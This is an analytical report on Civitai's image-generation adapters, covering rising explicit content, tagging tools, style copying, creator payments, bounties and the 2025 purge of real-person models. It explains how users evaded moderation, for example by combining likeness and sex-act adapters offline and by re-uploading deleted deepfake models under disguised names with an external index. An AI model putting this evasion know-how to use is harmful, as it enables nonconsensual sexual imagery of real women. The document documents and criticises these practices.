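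| July 2023 | 324,691 | 50% |
| January 2024 | 817,261 | 59% |
| June 2024 | 2,968,333 | 79% |
| December 2024 | 5,539,773 | 80% |

Most of the rise came in two periods. The share jumped to 51% in February 2023, stayed close to 50% until September, then climbed to 79% by June 2024 and levelled off. The monthly number of PG images also grew, by 72-fold between January 2023 and December 2024, but the number rated above PG grew about 400-fold. Wagner and Cetinic believe the site's rewards for popular content contributed, though the trend alone can't separate their effect from that of new users or new base models.

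MiVOLO, a classifier that estimates age and gender, found 29,073 people in a sample of 40,636 images, with an average of 6.24 women for every man. This is an unweighted average of 24 monthly ratios, and the early ones are based on very few images (26 in January 2023). From June 2023 onwards, the ratio stayed between five and seven every month, while the share of explicit images rose from 50% to 80%.

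Images of women were more often explicit than images of men, but the gap narrowed during 2024. In January, 69% of the images of women and 48% of those of men had a rating above PG. By December, the figures were 86% and 75%.

### How far to trust the classifiers

Civitai's ratings come from Amazon Rekognition (a commercial image-recognition service), human reviewers, and open-source classifiers that Wagner and Cetinic could not identify. They cite research showing that NSFW classifiers wrongly flag images of women more often than images of men. Some of the gap between women and men may therefore come from the software. Because most of the people in the images are women, the same error also inflates the overall NSFW share.

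A constant error of this kind could not produce a rise from 41% to 80%, but a change in how the site rates images could. Gorwa and Veale (2023), in *Moderating Model Marketplaces*, describe how the site started with little moderation and later adopted written rules and Amazon's software. But the rules date from 2023, and more than half of the rise came between December 2023 and June 2024, so the rules are unlikely to explain most of it.

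MiVOLO sorts everyone into two genders by appearance, and classifiers of this type tend to make more mistakes on people with darker skin. Many Civitai images mix photographic and cartoon features, and MiVOLO may have counted some cartoon figures as people. That matters most for its age estimates, which averaged 24 for women and 31 for men, because age is hard to judge from an anime face. The six-to-one ratio is too large for these errors to explain.

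### The prompts "woman" and "man"

An adapter runs on top of a checkpoint, so the checkpoint's own tendencies also affect every picture. To identify those tendencies, Wagner and Cetinic gave the ten most-downloaded checkpoints the one-word prompts "woman" and "man", which left the clothes, pose and setting to the model. They kept the number of steps, the guidance scale (how strongly the program follows the prompt) and the starting noise the same, so only the checkpoint and the prompt varied.

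The women were mostly nude, and the men often wore professional clothes. The original Stable Diffusion 1.5 and Stable Diffusion XL also showed this difference, but less strongly. Most of the ten checkpoints descend from one of those two models, which suggests that the people who fine-tuned and merged them strengthened an existing bias. Somebody who adds a harmless detail enhancer to one of these checkpoints may therefore get nudity without prompting for it or using an adapter meant to produce it.

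The test used only one starting noise, so each checkpoint produced one picture per word, and another noise might have given a different picture. Chance is unlikely to explain the same pattern across ten checkpoints, but the ten results are not independent. People on Civitai often merge each other's checkpoints, so several of the ten may have inherited the bias from a common ancestor.

### One tagger, thousands of adapters

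Adapters made by strangers can also be alike because their makers used the same software to caption the training pictures. Each picture needs a caption, such as the "zorvik" label on all the cartoon fox drawings. Writing captions by hand is slow, so most trainers run an *auto-tagger*, a program that lists what is in a picture.

The most common auto-taggers learned their vocabulary from Danbooru, an image board for anime art whose users label each picture in great detail. Danbooru has many sexually explicit tags and comparatively few for subjects such as nature or art history. Popular training programs include these taggers, so people who have never visited Danbooru end up using its terms. For example, the file of one adapter, for a character called Kasumi, lists 108 training pictures, all captioned with the tags "1girl" and "solo". "Japanese clothes" appeared in 79 captions, "breasts" in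 62 and "sword" in 51.

Wagner and Cetinic looked for such captions in the 40,000 most-downloaded files and could identify the tagger for about 11,000. More than 70% of these matched Danbooru's vocabulary. Another 14% matched CLIP Interrogator, which writes descriptive sentences and has no explicit sexual terms in its word list. Danbooru tags also appeared in 42.6% of the adapters depicting real people, so their makers were using a vocabulary for anime drawings to describe photographs.

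Training links a tagger's labels to features of the pictures, so adapters from many makers who use the same tagger respond to the same words, and a prompt such as "1girl, solo, red dress" works across all of them. A trigger word also picks up features that the captions leave out because the tagger's vocabulary doesn't cover them. Suppose someone trains an adapter on thirty photographs of a friend at a mountain lake, and the tagger lists her hair, clothes and figure in detail but labels the scenery only as "outdoors". Her trigger word may then bring the lake with it, while users get precise control over her clothes and body. A tagger that regularly mislabels some garment would pass that mistake to every adapter whose maker relied on it.

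About half of the files with readable captions contained at least one tag from Danbooru's sexual categories. Roughly 5.6% included tags that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors, and 2.1% included the tag "rape". Wagner and Cetinic conclude that captioning tools significantly influence what adapters produce.

Their figures show that the vocabulary is common, but are weaker evidence that it influences the images. Any tagger that has sexual tags will apply them to pornography, so the tags may only describe the training images the maker chose. Training two adapters on the same images, each with captions from a different tagger, would test whether the vocabulary itself affects the output.

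The 11,000 files may also be unrepresentative. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026), a study of ways to find adapters that produce child sexual abuse material, reports that fewer than a quarter of the LoRAs on a large hosting site contain detailed training records. Whether a file contains these records depends largely on the training software. If the programs that save captions are also the ones that include Danbooru taggers, the 70% figure overstates the taggers' share among all adapters.

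This makes it harder to tell whether a trait has spread from one model to another. Two adapters may both produce the same sort of figure for "1girl" even though neither maker used the other's file. The similarity then comes from their tools and training pictures rather than from transfer between the models.

### The dispute over SamDoesArts

Some adapter makers train on the work of a single living artist. According to The Mirror (2023), a school newspaper, the digital artist Sam Yang (SamDoesArts online) discovered in late 2022 that people had trained an image generator on his work. At the time, people usually copied a style with DreamBooth, a Google technique that fine-tunes the whole model, rather than with a LoRA.

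One Reddit user compared several of these models in a post called "Battle of the Sams!", which showed eight pictures of a woman against a desert night. Isabel Liu reports in *AI-generated art threatens human creators* that Yang publicly objected that the makers had used 300 of his artworks without his consent. The Reddit user replied that artists should not take offence, because Stable Diffusion could recreate Yang's work and might even improve it.

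The protest brought Yang more imitators. *Too dangerous to live, too unregulated to die*, a blog post from December 2022, mentions a competition to imitate him best, which its author thought was mostly a way to promote a model-sharing site. In their account of the case, Gorwa and Veale mention the Streisand effect, in which an attempt to suppress something draws more attention to it.

Civitai emailed Yang. By 29 December 2022 it had also announced that it would accept takedown requests from artists if a model specifically imitated them. Many of its users were angry, and one published an open letter against the policy.

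Yang's argument is about consent and income. The makers needed his pictures to build the models, he had refused permission, and customers who can generate a picture in his style have less reason to pay him for one. The other side points out that copyright protects particular works but not styles. Both arguments appear in *Legal issue(s)*, a complaint on Hugging Face about a model in Yang's style. The first reply was "Styles are not copyrighted." A later one asked whether Yang had a licence for the prints he sells of scenes from the Netflix series *Squid Game*. That may be a fair question, but it does not answer his complaint about consent.

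Moayeri, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements In the Era Of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, argue that the lack of protection for styles should be reconsidered, and they propose a way to measure style copying. They count an artist's style as unique if a classifier can consistently recognise the artist's works, then test whether the classifier also attributes generated images to that artist. Using simple prompts with three popular image models, they found that about 20% of 372 prolific artists were at risk of having their style copied. They tested general models, so the figure doesn't include adapters trained on one artist's pictures, which should copy that artist more closely.

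Copying pictures to train on them is a separate legal question from copying their style, and it is harder for a website to judge. If somebody uploads a copy of Yang's painting, a moderator can compare it with the original. But a model file contains only numbers, and it can produce pictures that resemble Yang's work closely, loosely or not at all. Gorwa and Veale identify this as the main difficulty for sites that host models, which can both contain other people's material and serve as open-ended tools.

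Hugging Face's staff have resorted to copyright procedure in at least one such case. In *Copyright infringement*, Bwant complained that a user had trained a model on Bwant's artwork as part of a harassment campaign. A staff member asked the two to settle it and, failing that, asked Bwant for a takedown notice under the DMCA, the US law that lets copyright holders ask websites to remove infringing material. Such a notice must identify a copyrighted work, so imitation of a style alone would not be enough. Civitai's 2022 policy went further, requiring an artist to show only that the model specifically imitated them.

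Taking a model down from one site does not remove it from the computers of people who already have it, and an adapter can also restore a style that a base model has lost. In November 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0 with a new text encoder, the part that turns a prompt into numbers. Fortune (2022) reported that prompts could no longer reproduce the style of named artists such as the Polish fantasy painter Greg Rutkowski, and that celebrities and explicit images were harder to generate. Rutkowski's name had been one of the most used in prompts. He had said "My work and future are under a huge question mark", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Popular fantasy artist claims AI has ripped him off more than Picasso*. He later became a plaintiff in a lawsuit against Stability AI, according to the Center for Art Law.

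By July 2023 a Civitai user had posted a LoRA in Rutkowski's style. Futurism quotes the maker as explaining that Rutkowski's name had been among the most used in prompts for version 1.5 and was "mostly gone", so training a LoRA seemed a good idea. The maker called the result imperfect but "close enough". Stability AI could do little about it, because anyone with the base model and some of Rutkowski's pictures could train another.

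## Downloads, bounties and payments on Civitai

Rutkowski's style came back because a Civitai user noticed that people missed it. The whole site might work this way, with popular kinds of adapter multiplying and unpopular kinds dying out, as animals do under natural selection. This comparison can be tested. Selection requires a population whose members differ, a copying process that preserves the differences, and some differences that affect how often a member is copied.

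### Files that differ, and two kinds of copying

In *Exploring the Use of Abusive Generative AI Models on Civitai*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) collected records of all 87,042 models on Civitai as of 15 December 2023, along with 2.7 million images. LoRAs and their close variants made up 84% of the models. They used ChatGPT to group the most common tags into themes. About 65% of the models had a tag for fictional characters or entertainment, 35% had one for an art style or culture, and 17% had one for sexual content.

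Downloading a LoRA puts an identical copy on someone's computer but usually doesn't lead to a new adapter on the site. New adapters come from makers who see what exists and train something similar on their own pictures, copying the idea rather than the file. Some people do upload other makers' files, but Civitai began refusing these in October 2026, according to Releasebot's *Civitai Release Notes* (2026). Merging also carries an adapter's trait into new checkpoints, but the download figures don't capture this.

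Selection could act on downloads, if files with a certain trait attract more of them, and on uploads, if makers respond by producing more files with that trait. Only the effect on uploads would change what the site contains.

### Which models people downloaded

Civitai labels models that make sexual content and models that depict real people. In December 2023, 7,614 models (8.75% of the total) had the sexual content label and 13,516 (15.5%) had the real person label. Wei and colleagues compared each group with all the other models.

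| Average per model | Sexual content | All others | Real person | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads | 3,843 | 1,156 | 582 | 1,539 |
| Favourites | 569 | 177 | 67 | 238 |
| Images posted | 36.4 | 24.2 | 11.1 | 27.9 |
| Tips, in Buzz | 70 | 37 | 7 | 45 |

These averages give each group's share of all downloads. Sexual-content models contribute 0.0875 × 3,843, or about 336, and the remaining models contribute 0.9125 × 1,156, or about 1,055. Sexual-content models therefore received 336 of every 1,391 downloads, or 24%, although they were less than 9% of the files. By the same calculation, real-person models received 6.5% of the downloads, although they were 15.5% of the files.

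Sexual-content models had a threefold lead in downloads, but their content may not fully explain it. Wei and colleagues pooled checkpoints with LoRAs and old files with new ones. If the sexual-content models included more checkpoints, which suit more users, or more early files, that would account for part of the gap. Users can also sort models by downloads, which puts the most popular ones in front of more people, so early luck can lead to a large gap between two equally good adapters.

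The evidence that downloads then influenced uploads is even weaker. Real-person models averaged just over a third as many downloads as other models, so if makers had responded to downloads, the real-person share of the site should have shrunk. A year later, when the site had more than twice as many files, Wagner and Cetinic found that about 15% of the adapters still carried the real-person label. Makers seem to have kept uploading likenesses at about the same rate. Perhaps someone who wants an adapter of a particular actress trains one regardless of how many other people will download it.

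Sexual content is also more common among people who post images than among those who upload models. More than 58% of makers with at least three models had posted none with a sexual or "deepfake" tag, whereas 95% of people with at least three images had posted at least one with a sexual tag, and 30% had such a tag on every image. Models without the sexual-content label produced 88% of the images that Civitai labelled explicit. In about two-fifths of those cases, the prompt was explicit enough for OpenAI's moderation software to flag it. The images on the site could thus become more sexual without any change in the adapters.

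There was something like selection on downloads in 2023, though its strength is uncertain. The one available comparison of uploads over time shows no sign of it.

### Did makers of abusive models become prominent?

Wei and colleagues also asked whether sharing such material brought status. They mapped who followed whom among 214,218 accounts and compared people who had posted at least three models or images. Those who had shared at least three sexual or real-person models had a median of 1.5 times as many followers as those who had not. They also had 2.6 times the *betweenness*, a measure of how often a person lies on the shortest chain of follows between two others. The difference in followers was sixfold for people posting images. PageRank, which gives more credit for followers who are themselves widely followed, differed by less than 1%.

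Model makers who shared real-person models had higher standing than other makers, even though such models attracted fewer downloads, favourites and tips. One likely reason is that anyone who has posted three real-person models has probably posted many other things too, and prolific makers gain followers whatever they post. The data come from a single date, so they can't show whether makers gained their followers before or after posting such models. Wei and colleagues suggest that well-connected makers get more exposure and therefore more engagement, which is plausible but would need records over time to confirm.

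### What Civitai pays for

Civitai introduced its virtual currency, Buzz, in October 2023, along with rewards for activity. Users could also buy Buzz at 1,000 per dollar. Civitai's *Buzz changes*, a post from 2024, lists rewards for posting, reacting to others' work, following creators and reporting rule-breaking content. In April 2024 the site began charging Buzz for images generated on its servers, which gave people a reason to earn it. Civitai credits the rewards with a 65% rise in posts and a 50% rise in active creators after that change, but the post doesn't estimate what would have happened without them.

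According to the same post, Civitai tried cutting the reward for a user's first post of the day from 25 Buzz to 10 if the post contained only explicit images. It then went back to paying the same for all content. If the lower rate had stayed, researchers could have checked whether the number of explicit posts fell.

Later in 2024 Civitai began giving makers a quarter of the Buzz that users spent on generating images. In an example from Civitai's *Creator Compensation*, an image costs 16 Buzz and uses one checkpoint and two LoRAs, so the makers share 4 Buzz. The checkpoint's maker receives 1 first, and the site divides the other 3 equally among the three files, so the checkpoint earns 2 Buzz and each LoRA earns 1. Users can add a tip, which the site splits evenly. These payments cover only use on Civitai's servers, so a LoRA earns nothing from them when people download it and run it at home.

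At first, few makers could turn Buzz into money. Civitai's *Path to Sustainability* announced a Creators Program that paid members for the Buzz they earned, but Civitai's *Evolving Our Creators Program* says the company could afford to admit only about 50 people. Members received $0.70 per 1,000 Buzz, so a LoRA used in a thousand of those 16-Buzz images would have earned its maker 70 cents.

Civitai also split Buzz into two currencies, Yellow and Blue. People could buy Yellow Buzz, tip it, offer it as bounties and eventually cash it out. Blue Buzz was free, and people could spend it only on services such as generating images and training LoRAs. According to Civitai's *Blue Buzz Adjustments*, users would now earn Blue for reacting, uploading and following, while makers would still earn Yellow when others collected their models or posted images made with them. The company later moved more of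 these rewards to Blue. *POST PSA*, a post by a Civitai user, quotes a reward of 50 Blue Buzz for each person who posts an image to a maker's model.

In 2025 a monthly pool replaced the fixed rate. Civitai sets aside part of the previous month's revenue, and makers "bank" Yellow Buzz to claim a proportional share, so each maker earns less when others bank more. In Civitai's example, a maker with 2% of the banked Buzz receives $700 from a pool of $35,000. Makers need a paid membership and a high enough "Creator Score", which depends on engagement, and they may not coordinate their banking. They can also charge for early access to a new model for up to 30 days. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reported that Civitai stopped paying for content depicting real people after pressure from payment companies.

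In October 2025, Civitai limited free Blue Buzz to images that are safe for work, partly so that it could take card payments again on a separate, tamer version of the site (Civitai, 2025). It also began paying LoRA makers in whichever kind of Buzz the user had spent. Explicit images on the main site now always cost Yellow Buzz, so the LoRAs used in them earned Buzz that counted towards the pool. Users could still make other images, such as landscapes, with Blue Buzz, which makers could not cash out. The changes may therefore have had the unintended effect of making LoRAs for explicit images better paid per image, on average, even though they made such images harder to produce for free.

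That advantage has shrunk. Since 1 November 2026, pay for generation has no longer counted towards banking, although makers still receive it as Buzz. Later that month, Civitai opened a service that lets users commission a LoRA or other work from a particular maker, according to Releasebot. The site holds the buyer's Buzz until the buyer accepts the result.

### Bounties

Since October 2023, Civitai users have been able to post a bounty for an adapter, describing what they want, attaching example images and offering Buzz for the best entry. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* found at least one bounty for an adapter depicting a private person with no significant public presence online.

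*A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) covers 4,847 bounties posted between 15 October 2023 and 30 January 2025. LoRAs were the most common request (2,984 bounties, or 62%), followed by images (1,475, or 30%). Requesters had awarded a prize in 84.1% of bounties, 14.4% had expired, and the rest were still open.

Ghosh and colleagues counted a bounty as not safe for work if Civitai had rated any of its example images R, X or XXX. By this measure, 43% of bounties were explicit, and 17% had at least one XXX image. Wagner and Cetinic's figures for posted images also include PG-13, so they are not comparable with this 43%. As a check, Ghosh and colleagues ran OpenAI's moderation software on the example images, and it agreed with Civitai's ratings for 77% of the bounties. Agreement rose to 84% when they treated R, the mildest of the three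 ratings, as safe.

Some people ask for explicit material in the text of a bounty but attach a harmless picture. To find these requests, the team gave the text and images of the 2,752 remaining bounties to GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model. They chose it after comparing two models' labels with one person's on 150 bounties. The added cases raised the explicit share to 48%. Requests for fictional characters came next, at 30%. Explicit requests made up 69% of video bounties and 47% of LoRA bounties. By September 2024 they made up more than half of each week's requests, and their share kept rising.

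Payments were small, averaging $6.00 for explicit bounties and $5.30 for others, with wide variation in both groups. They totaled about $27,300 over fifteen months. Comments on the bounties suggest that some requesters paid additional people unofficially, so the true total is probably higher. Even several times that amount would give people little financial reason to make one kind of adapter over another.

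### Requests for real people

The study also used GPT-4.1 to find bounties that asked for depictions of real people. A member of the team checked every candidate, discarded 23 and confirmed 323, or about one bounty in fifteen. Of these, 289 targeted women, 31 targeted men and one targeted a non-binary person, while two asked for several people or nobody specific. Actors and actresses were by far the largest group, followed by influencers, adult performers, artists and models. The study does not separately report how many of the 323 ended in an award.

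Only 24 of the 323 requests were explicit. That count is a poor guide to later use, because a LoRA trained on ordinary photographs of an actress can produce explicit pictures of her when used with a checkpoint that readily makes such pictures. In four cases the requester claimed to be asking for themselves or their spouse. One said so only after other users questioned the request, and Civitai's bounty page gave the supposed spouse no way to confirm it.

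Civitai displayed a notice on some of these pages that allowed only work-safe images and non-commercial use, and included instructions for the person depicted to request removal. The notice appeared on 86% of the milder requests but on 14 of the 24 explicit ones. In August 2024 the site banned bounties for real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued.

The busiest fifth of requesters posted 49% of the explicit bounties, 53% of the safe ones and 56% of those for real people. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone posts equally and approaches 1 if one person posts everything, was 0.37, 0.41 and 0.45 respectively. Explicit requests were therefore slightly less concentrated than the others, so it is unlikely that a handful of enthusiasts produced the upward trend. The higher concentration for real people is less certain, because there were only 323 such bounties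 and a few prolific requesters could account for it.

### What a bounty adds to a download count

A bounty on Civitai records what somebody wanted but had not found or made, when they wanted it and what they would pay. An expired bounty can be evidence of unmet demand, which download counts cannot show because they only measure interest in files that already exist.

Bounties overrepresent the gaps in the catalogue, since nobody needs to request what the site already offers in abundance. They are also few, with 4,847 requests compared with more than 200,000 files. An award is also weaker evidence of a new adapter than it appears. Releasebot lists an October 2026 fix for a fault that let requesters award a bounty to their own entry. That month Civitai also began checking whether an entry's files were already on another maker's page. If either problem existed in 2024, some of the awards in the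 study produced nothing new.

### Rewards, newcomers or better models

Ghosh and colleagues leave the cause of the growth in explicit requests to future research. The site's images also became more explicit, and there are at least three possible explanations. Rewards may have encouraged people to make explicit content, users who already wanted it may have arrived, or better base models may have made it easier to produce.

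The timing partly supports the idea that rewards increased the share of explicit images. The share first jumped in February 2023, eight months before Buzz existed, so Buzz cannot explain that jump. It rose again between September 2023 and June 2024, a period that includes the introduction of Buzz in October 2023 and of paid generation in April 2024. Wei and colleagues found that explicit images drew 1.6 times as many favourites and 1.5 times as much in tips as other images. But an explicit image earned an average of 0.55 Buzz in tips, or about a twentieth of a cent. If rewards mattered, attention and free generation probably mattered more than money.

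New users may have driven the growth in explicit content on Civitai. *Civiverse* (2024) analysed users' prompts and found that the explicit share grew as the site did. Wei and colleagues found that Civitai's prompts were already more explicit than those on Midjourney, a commercial image generator. OpenAI's software scored them at 0.286 on average for explicit content, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.007 for Midjourney's. Midjourney forbids sexual images, so people who wanted them had a reason to go elsewhere. The bounties also suggest growing demand, because requesters spend Buzz rather than earn it, so payments to makers would not explain why more people were asking for explicit work. However, these figures don't show whether new users had different tastes or existing users' tastes changed.

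*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) credits better models for a related change, a sharp increase in real-person models on Hugging Face and Civitai in August 2024. Flux came out that month, with better images and cheaper adapter training. LoRAs made up 80% of the models with Civitai's "celebrity" tag. Flux came too late to explain the rise in sexual images, whose share had already levelled off. Pony Diffusion V6 XL, a heavily retrained version of Stable Diffusion XL that readily makes explicit images, fits the dates better because it appeared in January 2024, in the middle of the second rise.

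These causes can also reinforce one another. A more capable base model attracts users who want its capabilities, and their attention rewards the people who make adapters for it. Monthly totals would look much the same whichever cause came first. Records of individual accounts would help. If newcomers caused the rise, people who joined before October 2023 should have kept posting roughly what they posted before. Comparing hubs would help too. If explicit content rose just as fast on a site without Buzz or bounties, Civitai's rewards could not be the main cause. *Monet* (2026), a study of harmful image models across several hubs, notes that earlier work mostly looked at one platform at a time.

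The October 2025 rule offers another test, because free users now had to get Yellow Buzz to make explicit images while the available base models stayed the same. A sharp fall in such images in the following weeks would show how much they had depended on free generation. The fall couldn't be used to measure how much makers care about being paid, because the rule also changed their pay.

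## Civitai's 2025 removal of real-person models and their reappearance elsewhere

Five months before the October 2025 rule, which covered a different group of adapters, Civitai took the blunter step of deleting every model that depicted a real person. Users had already copied many of the files, and journalists traced the copies to other sites.

### Who the models depicted

At the end of 2024, Civitai had 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times, according to *Deepfakes on Demand*, a paper by three researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute. Of the hundred most popular models, 97 depicted a woman, one a man and two mixed groups. The researchers also labelled more than 15,000 Stable Diffusion and Flux models on Civitai and Hugging Face by hand. Just over 2,000 of them imitated an identifiable person, who was a woman in 96% of cases.

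Many of the subjects were barely famous. The hundred most popular models received only a tenth of the downloads, and the others averaged fewer than 400 each. Wagner and Cetinic, whose records run to January 2025, found 16,078 different names among the site's likeness adapters. More than a thousand of the "Celebrity" models also had an Instagram tag, and the subject of one had fewer than 10,000 followers there.

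Far fewer people made these models than used them. The Oxford team counted 2,804 uploaders. About half had posted a single likeness, and one account had posted 975. Together they received about $1,500 in tips, or roughly four cents per model, so few can have done it for the money.

Making such a model takes about 20 pictures of the person, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory and as little as 15 minutes, according to *Deepfakes on Demand*. The team took these figures from model descriptions, a guide on Civitai and a YouTube tutorial, and did not test them. Some of the most popular models used about 200 pictures.

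Civitai already had a rule against showing real people in a "mature or suggestive context", but it applied only to pictures on the site, so a model of an actress was acceptable if its example images were tame. *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* (Maiberg, 2025) describes how people got round this. Emanuel Maiberg, a reporter at 404 Media, had followed online groups that share pornography of people who never agreed to it. Members downloaded one adapter for a person's likeness and another for a sexual act, combined them on their own computers, and posted the results on Telegram, social media or pornography sites. Civitai's moderators had no pictures to remove because the results never appeared on the site.

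### April and May 2025

In April 2025 Civitai changed its rules under pressure from payment processors. It banned depictions of incest, self-harm, several fetishes, guns pointed at people, and altered mental states such as hypnosis. 404 Media reported that content depicting real people could stay, but that Civitai would end payments for it and make it harder to find.

These changes were not enough to keep the processor. In *Credit Card Payments Pausing May 23, 2025* (2025), Civitai announced on 20 May that users would soon be unable to buy Buzz or memberships by card. The processor then left a day early. Civitai explained that some payment companies consider generative AI sites high-risk, especially those that allow adult content, even when the content is legal and moderated. When some users asked why it wasn't now reversing the April rules, it replied that doing so would end its talks with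 other processors.

Civitai then banned content based on real people on 22 May. Its *Policy Update* (2025) applied the ban to all models and images of real people, famous or private, even if the image was innocent. This included fan art of a film character if it showed the actor, such as Harrison Ford as Indiana Jones. Uploaders could still access their own files for a short time.

Civitai said the removal was "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and had to be finished that week. It also cited stricter laws, including the US Take It Down Act, signed three days earlier, and the European Union's AI Act. The payment talks explain the urgency better, because neither law required a website to delete a model whose example pictures were harmless. Civitai had previously defended likeness models, and it said it was working on ways to verify consent that might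 let some of them return.

By 27 May, Maiberg had searched the site and found that the older models of real people were already gone. It is unclear whether the old bounty pages requesting such models survived, because the records that Ghosh and colleagues collected end in January 2025 and the May announcement mentions only models and images.

Removing the real-person models did not quickly restore card payments. In July, Maiberg (2025) reported in *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* that Civitai still had no processor.

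### Why more models disappeared than researchers had counted

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, which drew on data from Wagner and Cetinic. That is more than the 34,439 in *Deepfakes on Demand* or the 33,804 adapters that Wagner and Cetinic had found with Civitai's real-person flag.

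Growth probably explains most of the difference. Users uploaded almost 2,400 "Celebrity" models in December 2024. At that rate, they would have added about 11,000 more by 22 May, bringing the total to about 46,000. The April changes may have slowed uploads, but the monthly number had been rising until then.

The categories also differ. Uploaders chose the "Celebrity" tag themselves, and someone who trained an adapter on a former classmate had little reason to use it. Wagner and Cetinic counted only adapters, while the ban also covered checkpoints and film characters. The two earlier totals are close, but they are based on different labels and may not cover the same files. If many models had only one of the labels, the true number was well above 35,000 before 2025.

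### How the copies survived

Some users began saving files before the ban, when Civitai first said that payment companies were pressing it to change its rules. They organised on Discord and uploaded the files to Hugging Face. One shared software that transferred models in batches. By July the group had hundreds of members and was still finding and re-uploading removed models.

The copies on Hugging Face had names such as "LORA" or "Test model", and nothing on their pages showed whom they depicted. The group built an index on a separate website so that people could find them. A user could enter a removed model's name, its old Civitai address or its *hash*, a short string of characters computed from a file's contents. The index then described the model, showed sample pictures and linked to the copies.

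As a result, Hugging Face hosted the file without the person's name, which appeared only in the index on the other site. An actress or a moderator who searched Hugging Face for her name would find nothing.

404 Media found more than 5,000 copies by looking up deleted models from a spreadsheet that Wagner and Cetinic had supplied. That is about a tenth of what Civitai deleted, and it is a minimum because the reporter could find only copies that the index listed. One archivist said the group could not back up "many thousands" of models because Civitai had made them inaccessible sooner than the group expected.

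The spreadsheet also included each deleted model's hash. Identical files have the same hash whatever their names, so Hugging Face could have compared the list with its own files' hashes and found every unaltered copy without opening any files. An uploader can defeat this check by changing one byte. Wagner and Cetinic describe StopNCII, a service for victims that applies a similar idea to pictures. People submit hashes of their intimate images, and participating sites use them to find and block copies.

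### Tensor.Art and Hugging Face

Other makers moved their models to Tensor.Art, an image-generation and model-sharing site with a tool for importing files from Civitai. On 11 July 2025, seven weeks after Civitai's ban, Tensor.Art announced that it would "temporarily" restrict sexual content and models of real celebrities, and would switch off the import tool. Like Civitai, it depended on card payments, and it blamed the changes on requirements from card organisations and regulators. It also told users that the import tool had drawn it into the controversy over Civitai.

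Hugging Face acted more slowly and did less. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reported in July that the copies were still available more than a week after 404 Media's article. After Transformer sent Hugging Face a list of addresses, the company removed some but not all of them. It did not ban the few accounts that seemed to have uploaded much of the material, although banning them would probably have removed more files.

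Hugging Face already hosted likeness models before Civitai's ban added more. One of the models Transformer found there, for making sexual images of a teenage-looking actress, had been up for almost five months, so it predated the ban. The Oxford team also found 197 likeness models on Hugging Face at the end of 2024.

The sources disagree on whether Hugging Face's rules prohibited these files. 404 Media found nothing in the company's content policy that explicitly forbade models of real people. *Deepfakes on Demand* quotes a clause against content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented" and concludes that almost any such model would break it. The disagreement matters less for openly sexual models, because the policy also banned sexual content made without consent.

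### What the removal changed

Before the ban, anyone could search for a person's name on the world's largest site for image adapters, look at sample pictures and download the file. Afterwards, they had to know about an index or find someone who had kept a copy. In a Telegram channel for this kind of pornography, Maiberg saw members urging one another to save what they could, then complaining that the models were gone, including one prolific member who wrote that the removal "really affect me".

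This might matter because the models had far more users than makers. Before the ban, each uploader's models had averaged about 5,300 downloads. Most of the downloaders had presumably never trained an adapter, and training a replacement takes more effort than downloading one, even if it needs only 20 photographs and 15 minutes.

By the time Civitai removed the models, there may have been millions of copies on private computers, and makers could still post elsewhere. Maiberg expected the removal to slow people down only for a while. He also doubted that Civitai could keep out new models of little-known people, since software that recognises famous faces and names would not detect them.

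Neither 404 Media nor Transformer measured how many abusive images people made before and after May 2025, so the ban's effect on the abuse is unknown. The ban also made that effect harder to measure, because researchers had counted likeness models using Civitai's tags, flags and download totals, which disappeared with the pages. 404 Media could trace the copies only because Wagner and Cetinic had kept records of what Civitai deleted.

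### Arguments over the ban

The case for removal is based on consent and on harm that happens outside Civitai. The Oxford team saw no suggestion that anyone depicted in the roughly 2,000 models it examined had agreed. Wagner and Cetinic cite a 2023 industry estimate that 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that 99% of the victims were women. They add that the consequences for a victim range from a nuisance to suicide. A rule against explicit pictures on Civitai could not prevent this harm because people made the pictures at home, so the site could act only before they downloaded the models.

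Defenders of likeness models point out that they can have non-abusive uses. Two of the re-uploaded models depicted Vladimir Putin, and 404 Media allowed that someone might want to use them to mock or criticise him. A total ban prevents that use too. A site could exempt heads of state, but its moderators would then have to distinguish satire from believable fakes of things a president never did. Satire is a fair reason for a narrower rule but a weak reason to keep the whole collection, because the vast majority of the copies depicted female celebrities.

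Some subjects would also consent. An actor might want to license an official model, and plenty of people make adapters of themselves. But consent is hard to prove, as it was with the bounty requesters who claimed to be asking for themselves or a spouse. *Deepfakes on Demand* recommends requiring evidence of consent before a model goes up. Until a hub can do so, a ban harms consenting subjects relatively little, because they can still train an adapter and keep it to themselves. They lose the ability to distribute it publicly, which matters mainly to people who want to sell or promote their likeness.

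The strongest objection to the removal is that payment companies set the terms in private, without an order from any court or legislature. In April, the same pressure had already led Civitai to remove depictions of hypnosis, which have nothing to do with anyone's likeness. Someone can support the removal of real-person models and still worry that a card processor could end legal and harmless content in the same way. But the pressure changed the rules at two sites in under three months, while reporting on Civitai's likeness models since 2023 had not.

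### Working out what an adapter depicts

Hubs still largely rely on uploaders to describe their own files. SCOPE, a method from October 2026, tries to find a prompt that makes an adapter produce whatever it was trained to depict. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (Qiu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which presents the method, assumes that a moderator has the adapter and a compatible base model, but no description, trigger word or sample pictures that can be trusted.

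It starts from the weights. For one piece of a prompt, a layer receives a list of numbers z, and the adapter adds BAz to the layer's output, leaving aside the scale s. Any matrix BA can be broken down into a set of input directions v₁, v₂ and so on, each with a strength σ. The size of the adapter's response is then:

|BAz|² = σ₁²(v₁·z)² + σ₂²(v₂·z)² + …

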